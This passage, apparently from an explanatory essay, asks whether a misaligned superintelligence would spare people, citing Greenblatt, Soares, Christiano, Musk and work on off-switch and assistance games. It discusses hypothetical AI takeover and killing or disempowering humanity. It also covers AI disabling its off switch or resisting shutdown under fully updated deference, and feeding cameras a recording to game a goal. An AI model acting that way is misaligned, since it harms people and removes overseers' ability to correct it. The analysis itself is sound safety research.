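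Barnett points out that people whose wages collapsed could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But this requires someone to enforce their property rights and collect taxes. If a misaligned system had taken control, those protections would last only as long as it chose to keep them.

### Why people don't trade with ants

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to anyone who hopes a superintelligence would trade with people. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the comparison is wrong because ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, mending cracks, chasing away other insects and looking for leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of food a day.

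She thinks the main obstacle is communication. People can't tell ants what they want or promise them a reward, and ants may lack the memory to keep an agreement. If people could offer ants honey to leave the house, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. Even people with no useful skills could agree to get out of the way, which might take a system less effort than removing them by force.

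But communication isn't enough to guarantee a bargain. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and did so to give them orders. Moving out of the way also works better for ants than for people, because ants can go from the kitchen to the garden. If a system wanted most of the Earth's surface, people would have nowhere to go unless it kept a place for them.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares also replies that an AI would have no economic reason to keep trading with people if it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that requires no payment. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the broader claim that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

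Grace accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, but argues that AI might become powerful before then. A system could take control while people were still better at some jobs, and then have work for them for years. This depends on how quickly it could replace them, which Korhonen's model leaves open.

### Is a small cost a reason to spare people?

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone only if it wanted to. He is answering the many people who hope it would do so because the rest of the solar system is so much larger. He compares a system that had surrounded the Sun with collectors to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire. Sparing the Earth's tiny share of the light would be like Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which he doesn't do for everyone who would like the money.

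If a system wanted people to survive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because keeping every human body running takes only a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The argument that a system would spare people because the solar system is so large therefore depends on it caring about them at least slightly, and people disagree about whether it would.

One AI that left people alone would not be enough to keep people safe either. Yudkowsky says that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

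In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI would quite likely care at least slightly about humans. He guesses that killing everyone would increase its resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth livable would probably delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on protecting nature, helping strangers and honouring gods that many of their members don't believe in. Christiano expects AI systems' preferences to be messy too, so he sees little reason to be confident that they would include no concern at all for the civilisation that built them.

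Soares answers that his argument was about a completely indifferent system. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but it might satisfy that interest better with an "optimised" imitation of humanity than with existing people. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals, and so change nature profoundly. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

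Christiano's human examples support the claim that minds can have many small concerns, but they don't show that an AI would be concerned about the people who already exist. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for helping people is more likely than a mind chosen at random to care about them, but a concern that appears in conversation might not survive repeated self-improvement.

### Does caring a little mean giving a little?

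Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has tried to quantify this dispute in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees with Christiano that sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of a system's eventual resources, so even slight concern for them could be enough for it to do so.

One commenter objected that he was confusing a slight preference with a small share of the budget. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. And a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy, which a system might have many other uses for.

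Suppose a system cares only about the final result and values every galaxy equally. It will give up one galaxy in a billion for people only if it values their survival more than whatever else it could do with that galaxy. That holds however small the fraction is. The fraction's size matters more if the system gets less value from each extra galaxy, or if it objects to killing as an action.

Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means a willingness to accept such a loss, and that people often have such motives. Even people who mostly judge actions by their results probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thinks people are more likely to show such restraint than systems trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody has evidence from a system that could make this choice.

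### How many people might die?

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He separates three causes:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| A desire to kill people or drastically alter them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
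| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

For industrial expansion, he gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. That leaves about a 70% chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough. The motive could fail if the AI was extremely impatient, if several AI systems were racing to expand, or if saving people was such a low priority that no system acted on it.

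An AI that wasn't overwhelmingly powerful might also kill people to improve its chances of taking over or staying in power, and failed takeover attempts could kill many. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Delaying a few days to spare people would matter little in the long run but could lose a war, so an AI's slight concern for people would offer them little protection.

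These numbers are judgements, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. The result for industrial expansion depends heavily on the 85% figure. If someone who agreed more with Soares replaced it with 10%, the chance that a small motive exists and works would drop from about 70% to 8%. Greenblatt doesn't think the difference should change what people do now, because a takeover would leave humanity without power even if nobody died.

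### Resistance, later usefulness and other powerful agents

People would probably fight back, so avoiding them or bargaining with them could take fewer resources than attacking. But resistance also gives a system a reason to attack. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Another commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would use far less than a trillionth of the system's resources. If so, the threat people pose matters mainly early on, before the system has the resources for such guards.

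People might also prove useful for something the system hasn't thought of yet. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, argues that bringing humanity back after destroying it could take more resources than sparing it, and that the resurrected people would have less reason to trust the AI. This gives a system a reason to wait, though it might only need to keep detailed records and a few people rather than all eight billion.

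Finally, a system might expect other powerful agents to care how it treated people. It could meet aliens who would pay for humanity's survival, or suspect that it was in a simulation run to test its behaviour. Greenblatt gives these possibilities some weight. Soares thinks it plausible that a system would sell aliens scans of human brains, but he counts the destruction of everyone's bodies as death even if copies of their minds later run elsewhere.

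### Surviving without freedom

A system could keep people alive and still leave them badly off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. People could be disempowered in this way even if they remained numerous and prosperous.

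How well people lived would depend on why the system kept them. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans while keeping people alive in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the system's resources. A system with only a weak preference for human survival might choose whichever arrangement satisfied it with the fewest resources.

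Chickens show that being useful can make a species numerous without giving its members good lives. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than any wild bird species, because people want their meat and eggs. Farmers typically kill chickens raised for meat at about six weeks old, although chickens can live for years. People have bred these birds to grow so fast that many have trouble walking.

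Pet dogs usually do much better. Many get food, medical care and affection, and few would survive long in the wild. But their owners decide where they live, whether they breed and often when they die. Over many generations, people have also bred dogs for obedience and friendliness, and for features such as flat faces that make it hard to breathe.

A system that kept people for their labour could breed or train them to be more productive and less rebellious. One that kept people because it was fond of them might make them comfortable but never let them make an important decision. Later generations might not object if the system had shaped their preferences too.

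## Would it keep people because it found them interesting?

Elon Musk founded an AI company, xAI, partly on the hope that a superintelligence would want to keep people around because they are interesting. At its launch in July 2023, he said it would build general AI with the "overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023). The blogger Scott Alexander opposed the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), which quotes Musk's reasoning that a "maximally curious" AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

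James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that life helps keep the Earth habitable, had a similar hope in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings to think about 10,000 times faster than people and to watch human life much as a gardener watches plants. But most of his confidence came from the practical argument that these beings would need a cool planet, and so would protect the living things that help keep it cool.

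In that argument, life is a resource. The argument doesn't clearly apply to people, because forests and ocean algae can affect the climate without human help. An AI that tended life the way a gardener tends plants might also remove the species it didn't want, which could include humans.

### What Musk says now

Musk still describes xAI's mission as understanding the universe. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a system must exist and be curious to do this, so it would want intelligence to last and spread, and would also want to see what becomes of humanity. Getting rid of people, he said, would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and would lose the information that humanity contains. He called these "only probabilities" and said he didn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

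Patel objected that people also try to understand the universe but haven't helped chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that people have created protected areas for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. This is true, but chimpanzees are still endangered. American laboratories also kept them for decades and infected some with hepatitis to test vaccines, because their similarity to people made them useful.

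Patel also asked why a curious AI wouldn't turn people into something more interesting. Musk replied that a few more identical robots would add very little. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz points out that the AI could make the robots different from each other. People are more interesting than rocks, but a system looking for the most interesting use of its resources would compare people with everything else it could make.

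Musk also wants AI to be rigorously truth-seeking. He thinks that making an AI say things it doesn't believe could drive it insane, citing HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take astronauts to their destination but keep its nature secret from them, so it concluded that it should deliver them dead. Patel replied that some excellent physicists worked for the Nazis, so being right about physics doesn't give a system good values. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, arguing that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

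### What did Musk mean by a "biological bootloader"?

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls an August 2014 tweet in which Musk hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

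*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI also read it as a claim that people are building the species that will come after them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents the post more mildly, as a new version of Musk's old warning, and notes that he remained concerned about AI safety.

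Musk's next interview to appear, with the biographer Walter Isaacson, aired on 20 October. In 虎嗅网's abridged Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk compares people's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve whose human neighbours mostly leave them alone. This doesn't settle the dispute because, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he recorded the interview on 6 August, two months before the post.

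He answered the question more directly in an interview with *Tablet* magazine that aired on 1 December, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) also translates. He said people should remain as a backup even though machine intelligence would far exceed theirs, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. His preferred future resembles Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish.

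The post didn't say that people should disappear, but it also didn't make their survival part of success. Musk had told Patel that he was "very pro-human", and also that a future full of intelligence would be good, "ideally" with human intelligence in it. He most likely wants people to survive but would not regard a future without them as a complete failure. His idea of people as a backstop is also a different argument from curiosity, because it depends on people being useful rather than interesting.

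### Wanting to know and needing to know

A system can want knowledge for its own sake or because the knowledge is useful. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity Is Not Useful* gives the example of a child who learns about dinosaurs because they love them, not to make useful predictions. A general who studies an enemy's plans usually has a more practical motive.

The value of information measures how useful a fact is. It is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns the fact first. Suppose a system must choose between plan X, which is worth 100, and plan Y, which is worth 150 with probability 0.2 and 60 otherwise. On average, Y is worth

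0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 60 = 78

so without more information the system should choose X. If it could find out beforehand how Y would turn out, it would choose Y when Y was worth 150 and X when it wasn't. Its expected result would then be

0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 100 = 110

Learning the fact is therefore worth 10.

Plan Y might be to build a power station near a city, and the unknown fact might be whether the residents would resist. The system would have a reason to study them if doing so used up less than 10 units of value. Once it knew the answer, learning it again would be worth nothing. If Y could never be worth more than 100, learning the answer would be worth nothing even the first time, because the system would choose X anyway.

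People change their minds, so a system that shared a planet with them might have to keep studying them. But it could also make them easier to predict by restricting what they can do or by getting rid of them. Mowshowitz notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Humanity's disappearance would be a loss to someone who loved studying people, but a system that needed only to predict them would just have less to predict.

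### Machines that seek surprise

Researchers have built a simple kind of curiosity into learning systems. In some video games, an agent that presses buttons at random may never earn a point, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers can give it an extra reward for surprise, such as

surprise reward = (what happened − what the agent predicted)²

with both written as numbers. The agent then seeks out things it can't yet predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues used this method to train an agent on Super Mario Bros. It learned to cross more than 30% of the first level with no reward from the game itself.

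The method has a weakness known as the "noisy TV" problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change channels, with a random picture each time. The agent couldn't learn to predict the next picture, so it kept getting rewards from the television and took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze.

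Schmidhuber's remedy, proposed in the early 1990s, was to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for being surprised. Random pictures soon stop being rewarding, because the agent never gets better at predicting them. But the agent also gets no further reward from anything it has already learned to predict.

Neither version offers people much security. Human behaviour has patterns, so a system built to seek surprise might prefer random static. One built to improve its predictions might study people intensely, then stop once its predictions no longer improved. That could take a long time because human societies are complicated, but a fast system with millions of copies could finish quickly. These experiments show that an agent designed to be curious can become fixated on noise, but they used simple agents in games, and a superintelligence might be curious in some other way.

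### Would any intelligent system be curious?

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence wouldn't have to be curious. They accept that a capable system has to investigate the world, since it would otherwise stay ignorant, but argue that it doesn't need to enjoy doing so. Someone who hears squawking in the bathroom feels curious and goes to look. A different kind of mind could notice that strange noises have often been worth checking and adopt a policy of checking them.

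Such a mind might even investigate better than people do. People once thought that an angry Thor caused lightning. The mathematics of lightning is a far more useful explanation, but students today often find it boring.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the system would want to give itself the pleasure of curiosity. They compare this to taking a pill that delights someone whenever they open a car door. Opening the door helps a person get to the shops, but the pill would not make them better at shopping, and might make them worse if they couldn't stop opening and closing the door.

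Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. This is plausible if the AI values curiosity only as a means to something else. If discovery were one of its final goals, it would have reason to keep that goal. They allow that training could give an AI some instincts of this kind, but they expect these to look very different from human curiosity.

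A curious AI might also find something better to study than people. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could build other minds, and that for almost any set of values the most fascinating minds wouldn't be human. This argument is strong if the AI wants to put every atom to its most interesting use. It is weaker if the AI's interest in each subject fades as it learns more, because it would then want to study many different things. People might be one of them, especially since keeping them would take only a small share of its resources.

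### What scientists do with fruit flies

Alexander criticizes the xAI plan by pointing out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. It might also find both interesting, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it could move on to something else once it had learned enough, as scientists have done with colonies of happy rats.

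He also doubts that developers could create the kind of curiosity they wanted. Suppose they rewarded an AI whenever it seemed curious, and it uncovered Mayan cities and sent probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. The easiest way to get that could be to empty the solar system, since nothing would be left to be wrong about. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might stop people from having children, because new people would make the world harder to know.

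Alexander thinks developers should first make AI that follows orders. If Musk told an obedient AI to be curious and it started dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI whose final goal was curiosity would have no reason to listen. This is a good reason not to make curiosity an AI's only goal, although an obedient AI could also be dangerous if its owner gave it bad orders. Alexander still considers Musk's goal of understanding the universe an admirable one for an AI, as long as the AI's safety doesn't depend on it.

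### Samples, records and simulations

People are the only known source of some kinds of information. For example, no other technological civilisation is available to study, so a system that expected to meet aliens might learn a lot from this one. But many questions about people in general need only a sample. If a system chose n people at random to estimate how common some trait is, its 95% margin of error would be at most about

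0.98 / √n

With a sample of 10,000 people, the margin of error is about one percentage point. Studying all 8.3 billion would make the answer more precise, but few decisions would depend on the difference.

Individuals matter more if the system wants to know about each life, but it could still keep records instead of people. Zheng and Meister estimated the information rate of human behavior at 10 bits per second. At that rate, a record of everything a person does in 80 years would take up about 3 gigabytes, and records for everyone alive would fit on fewer than a million large hard drives. Those records wouldn't show what people would have done in other circumstances.

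An AI that found people interesting could simulate them. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the sunlight that grows one person's food could instead power chips that match about four human brains. Copying a particular person might take far more computing than matching a brain's general abilities, and nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail. But much cruder simulations might be enough. Alexander compares these to the citizens in the game SimCity, who are little more than sets of preferences about traffic. He doesn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, and thinks the AI wouldn't care.

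Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to value people as historical relics. If it did, they suggest, it might preserve human brains in something like amber, or store a digital description of how people's atoms were arranged. Either could satisfy an interest in history without keeping anyone alive.

### Would it leave a living society alone?

The best argument that curiosity could protect a free civilisation is that living societies keep producing new things. Nobody in 1900 could have written down the music of 2000, and a system that had kept only records from 1900 would have missed it. An AI that wanted to know what people do without interference would have to leave them alone, and perhaps hide so that its presence didn't change their behaviour.

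An AI's interest in people would be an odd kind of protection. Curing a disease or stopping a war would interfere with what the system was trying to observe, so it might let both run their course. Musk hopes that AI will bring people abundance, which would require the system to have goals beyond observation. The system might also cause harm itself, because observation is often a poor way to identify causes. For example, it would learn more about how a society responds to famine by causing one than by waiting for one.

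The system's search for novelty might also end. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then makes the best one over and over until the end of time. A system that studied people to find the most interesting kind of society could likewise finish its search and then allow only that kind.

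Training on human writing makes an AI more likely to be interested in people. Novels, histories and gossip are mostly about people, so a language model might come to share that interest, and perhaps some of the concern that often goes with it. This reason for interest could protect people better than any other, because human writing also explains why freedom matters to them.

But humans have not always been kind to people they found interesting. In 1906, the Bronx Zoo exhibited Ota Benga, a young man from the Congo, in its monkey house, and large crowds came to stare at him. Black ministers in New York protested, and the zoo ended the exhibit within weeks. An AI could learn either the crowd's attitude or the ministers' from human writing.

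## Could it misunderstand what people are or what they want?

A self-improving AI that misunderstood what people are could kill them as a result. Uncertainty about what people want might instead protect them, and some researchers want to build it into AI.

### When the picture of the world changes

People state goals in terms of some picture of the world, or ontology. A self-improving system will probably replace its picture with a better one, and the old goal may then have no clear meaning. Peter de Blanc named this problem in a paper for the Singularity Institute, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new picture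 might not include them at all. The agent then has to decide what its goal means before it can plan anything.

De Blanc suggested translating the goal from the old picture into the new one. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. His program searched for the translation that best predicted events in each picture from the other. It matched the two right-hand ends, so the agent kept a sensible goal. The new middle position matched the old second and third positions about equally. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second position, the new middle one would have counted as about half a success.

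De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it becomes impractical for large models. Its only measure of a translation is the translation's predictions, which can't determine who counts as a person.

### Whom would "protect humans" cover?

Suppose an AI has the goal "protect humans", and its picture of the world contains only ordinary living people. Everyone in that picture has a human body, has a human mind and was born. A more detailed picture can include things with only some of these traits. An embryo has human DNA but no thoughts. An upload, a copy of someone's brain running as software, might have that person's memories but no body. A simulated person might think like a human without ever having lived outside a computer.

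| What "human" comes to mean | Embryo | Upload | Simulated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living organism with human DNA | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A mind that works like a human mind | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| Someone who was born, or a copy of them | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |

Under the first definition, the system might delete a million uploads to save electricity but forbid fertility clinics from discarding frozen embryos. Under the second, it could scan everyone's brain, destroy their bodies in the process and conclude that nobody had died. If it also wanted as many humans as possible, it might replace people with simulations, which might need less energy. Under the third, it would protect everyone now alive but might not object if nobody ever had another child.

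All three definitions cover every ordinary person alive today, so the system's early behaviour wouldn't reveal which one it would adopt. More intelligence might not settle the question, because people who agree on all the biology still disagree about embryos. A system that tried to preserve its goal would still have to decide what the goal meant.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by the system's inputs, such as a reward signal, because those inputs stay the same when its picture of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because the inputs only stand in for what people care about, and the system might manipulate them. A system whose goal was for its cameras to show safe, healthy people could achieve it by feeding the cameras a recording.

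### Wouldn't a superintelligence understand people?

A superintelligence would probably know more about human wishes than any person does. Those who still worry about misunderstanding usually argue that understanding a wish is different from having it as a goal. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and a genie throws the mother out. The genie may know that the person didn't mean this and not care, as in the title of an essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care".

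Language models have made this dispute more concrete. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) observes that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett separates the problem of producing something that can rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the problem of making an AI care about those ratings. He thinks GPT-4 showed that the first is easier than MIRI had suggested, but he does not claim that GPT-4 solved the second.

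MIRI's researchers answer that they always considered the second problem the hard one. Barnett agrees that they never expected AI to misunderstand human values, but he points to a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like that.

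Barnett is right that this is progress, but a model that rates outcomes as well as a person does may not be accurate enough to supply a superintelligence's goal. Suppose a model rates plans correctly except for one in a million, which it wrongly rates as excellent. Someone who uses it to rate a few hundred plans will probably never notice. A system that searches a billion plans for the highest rating will find about a thousand of these errors, and may well choose one. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand much better than human judgement. That seems fair for an adviser, but less so for a system that acts on its own ratings without anyone checking.

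Understanding could still make caring more likely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that AI systems learn very early what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution couldn't give early humans a desire for genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. But understanding doesn't always lead to caring. For example, Kutasov and colleagues' model learned about Claude's character without fully adopting it.

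### Why an uncertain machine might accept an off switch

An assistance game is a model of a person and a machine that share a goal that only the person knows. The machine has to work out the goal from what the person says and does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares this to telling an AI to maximise whatever is written on a piece of paper in a locked safe. If the AI starts making paperclips and its owner shouts "no", the AI has learned something about what the paper says and has a reason to stop.

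Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this idea to study shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and never errs, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so letting them decide is worth

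0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, even though its only goal is to help. The gain is the value of the information in the person's decision. A lightning strike that cut the power at random would carry no such information, so the robot would have no reason to allow one.

If the person makes the wrong choice one time in five, letting them decide is worth

0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 4

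which is still better than acting at once. But the advantage depends on how unsure the robot is.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Let a person who never errs decide | Let a person who errs one time in five decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

In this example, waiting is better than acting only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 90% confident does better by ignoring someone who errs one time in five. This is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will keep its off switch only if the robot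 is uncertain.

Developers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with exaggerated doubt has a stronger reason to wait but is less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### What happens when it has learned enough?

Instead of leaving the decision to the person, the robot could also disable its off switch, study the person until it knew whether the action was good, and then act only if it was. In the original example this plan is worth 6, which is 2 more than waiting for someone who decides wrongly one time in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about what the person wants.

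MIRI calls the general difficulty "the problem of fully updated deference." A system that has learned everything it can about what people want has no further reason to defer to them. If it can foresee reaching that point, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it will still be running then.

This would do little harm if the system eventually learned what people want. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose developers only partly succeeded, so that it wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain and willing to learn, but only about the colour. When the developers try to shut it down, it asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

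The safeguard therefore depends on the system's prior, the probabilities it gives to different human wishes before seeing any evidence. If the prior gives people's actual wishes a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that programmers' mistakes in such a system can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. He prefers safeguards that need only one small, carefully checked part of the system to work. The form of the prior could also be wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe system must allow for people who don't rank some of their options.

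An AI can misunderstand what a person wants even if its prior doesn't rule out the right answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. The person's shape needs the next block at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot starts out only 30% confident in the correct shape. When the person puts a block at the side, its confidence rises to about 46%, because someone building the other shape would have done the same half the time. The robot still thinks the other shape is more likely, so it puts a block on top and ruins the structure. Starting with the top would have ruined it too. Whenever the robot begins more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, the person can't prevent the mistake.

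Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape could have shown that by starting with the top, so placing a block at the side clearly signals that they don't want it. They prove that this works for one class of games in which such signals are available.

Even with a correct prior and a perfectly rational person to consult, an AI might not always defer if it knows things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. Code for the old system does little harm on the new one, but code for the new system can crash the old one. Always asking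 permission is worth 1 on average, while running old code without asking and asking only about new code is worth 1.75. The paper also shows that giving the person more information can sometimes make the AI defer less.

In that example the person gains from the assistant's independence because both have exactly the same goal. But a superintelligence would know much that people don't, so it might often have a reason to bypass them. If its goal was slightly wrong, people would then have fewer chances to notice. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning in the first place.

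### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, answered MIRI's objections in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He thinks the paperclip example depends on an absurd prior, which rules out everything except paperclips in a few colours. With a broad prior, he argues, the system would gradually approach the truth, asking permission and acting cautiously along the way. If its goal ended up 0.1% wrong, people might still get 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone.

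Yudkowsky replies that a system stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can now write to end up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men mainly disagree about whether the AI could form a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

A small error in an AI's goal could cause a large loss, as the table of embryos and uploads suggests. Russell's figure of 99.9% depends on the assumption that the loss would be small. A system could get nearly everything about human welfare right and still accept a scan of someone's brain as a substitute for the living person. If uploads turned out not to be conscious, people would lose everything because of that one mistake.

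Russell also compares learning human values to computing a square root, where writing a correct method is real progress even if nobody yet knows the answer it will give. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full list of them. But he points out that if the rule is wrong, the system has as much reason to stop people from correcting the rule as it would to protect any other goal.

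### Has anyone built one?

Training doesn't obviously produce this kind of uncertainty. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of single responses. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this discourages a model from asking questions or hedging, because a confident answer can earn a high rating straight away. Russell replies that future systems may combine neural networks with parts that people program directly, like AlphaZero's search.

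AssistanceZero follows that approach. It extends AlphaZero to train an assistant that helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the player's plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possible designs. One part of its network predicts the design, another predicts the player's next move, and a search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions. When the assistant built some walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. A more standard training method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost it points.

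Laidlaw and colleagues only propose applying their method to language models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add a similar procedure to existing models. The assistant lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask for clarification satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

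Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning. The models seemed to use the extra effort to improve their answer to whatever they assumed the user meant. This is a small reason not to expect smarter systems to become more deferential by themselves. The users in the study were simulated. The procedure is also outside the model, so a system that could rewrite its own scaffolding could remove it.

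These assistants also treat people's wishes as something to discover. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change over time, but only in ways set before the game begins. A real AI could influence what people want, and might find it easier to make them want what it already provides than to satisfy their existing wishes.

### When doubt helps and when it doesn't

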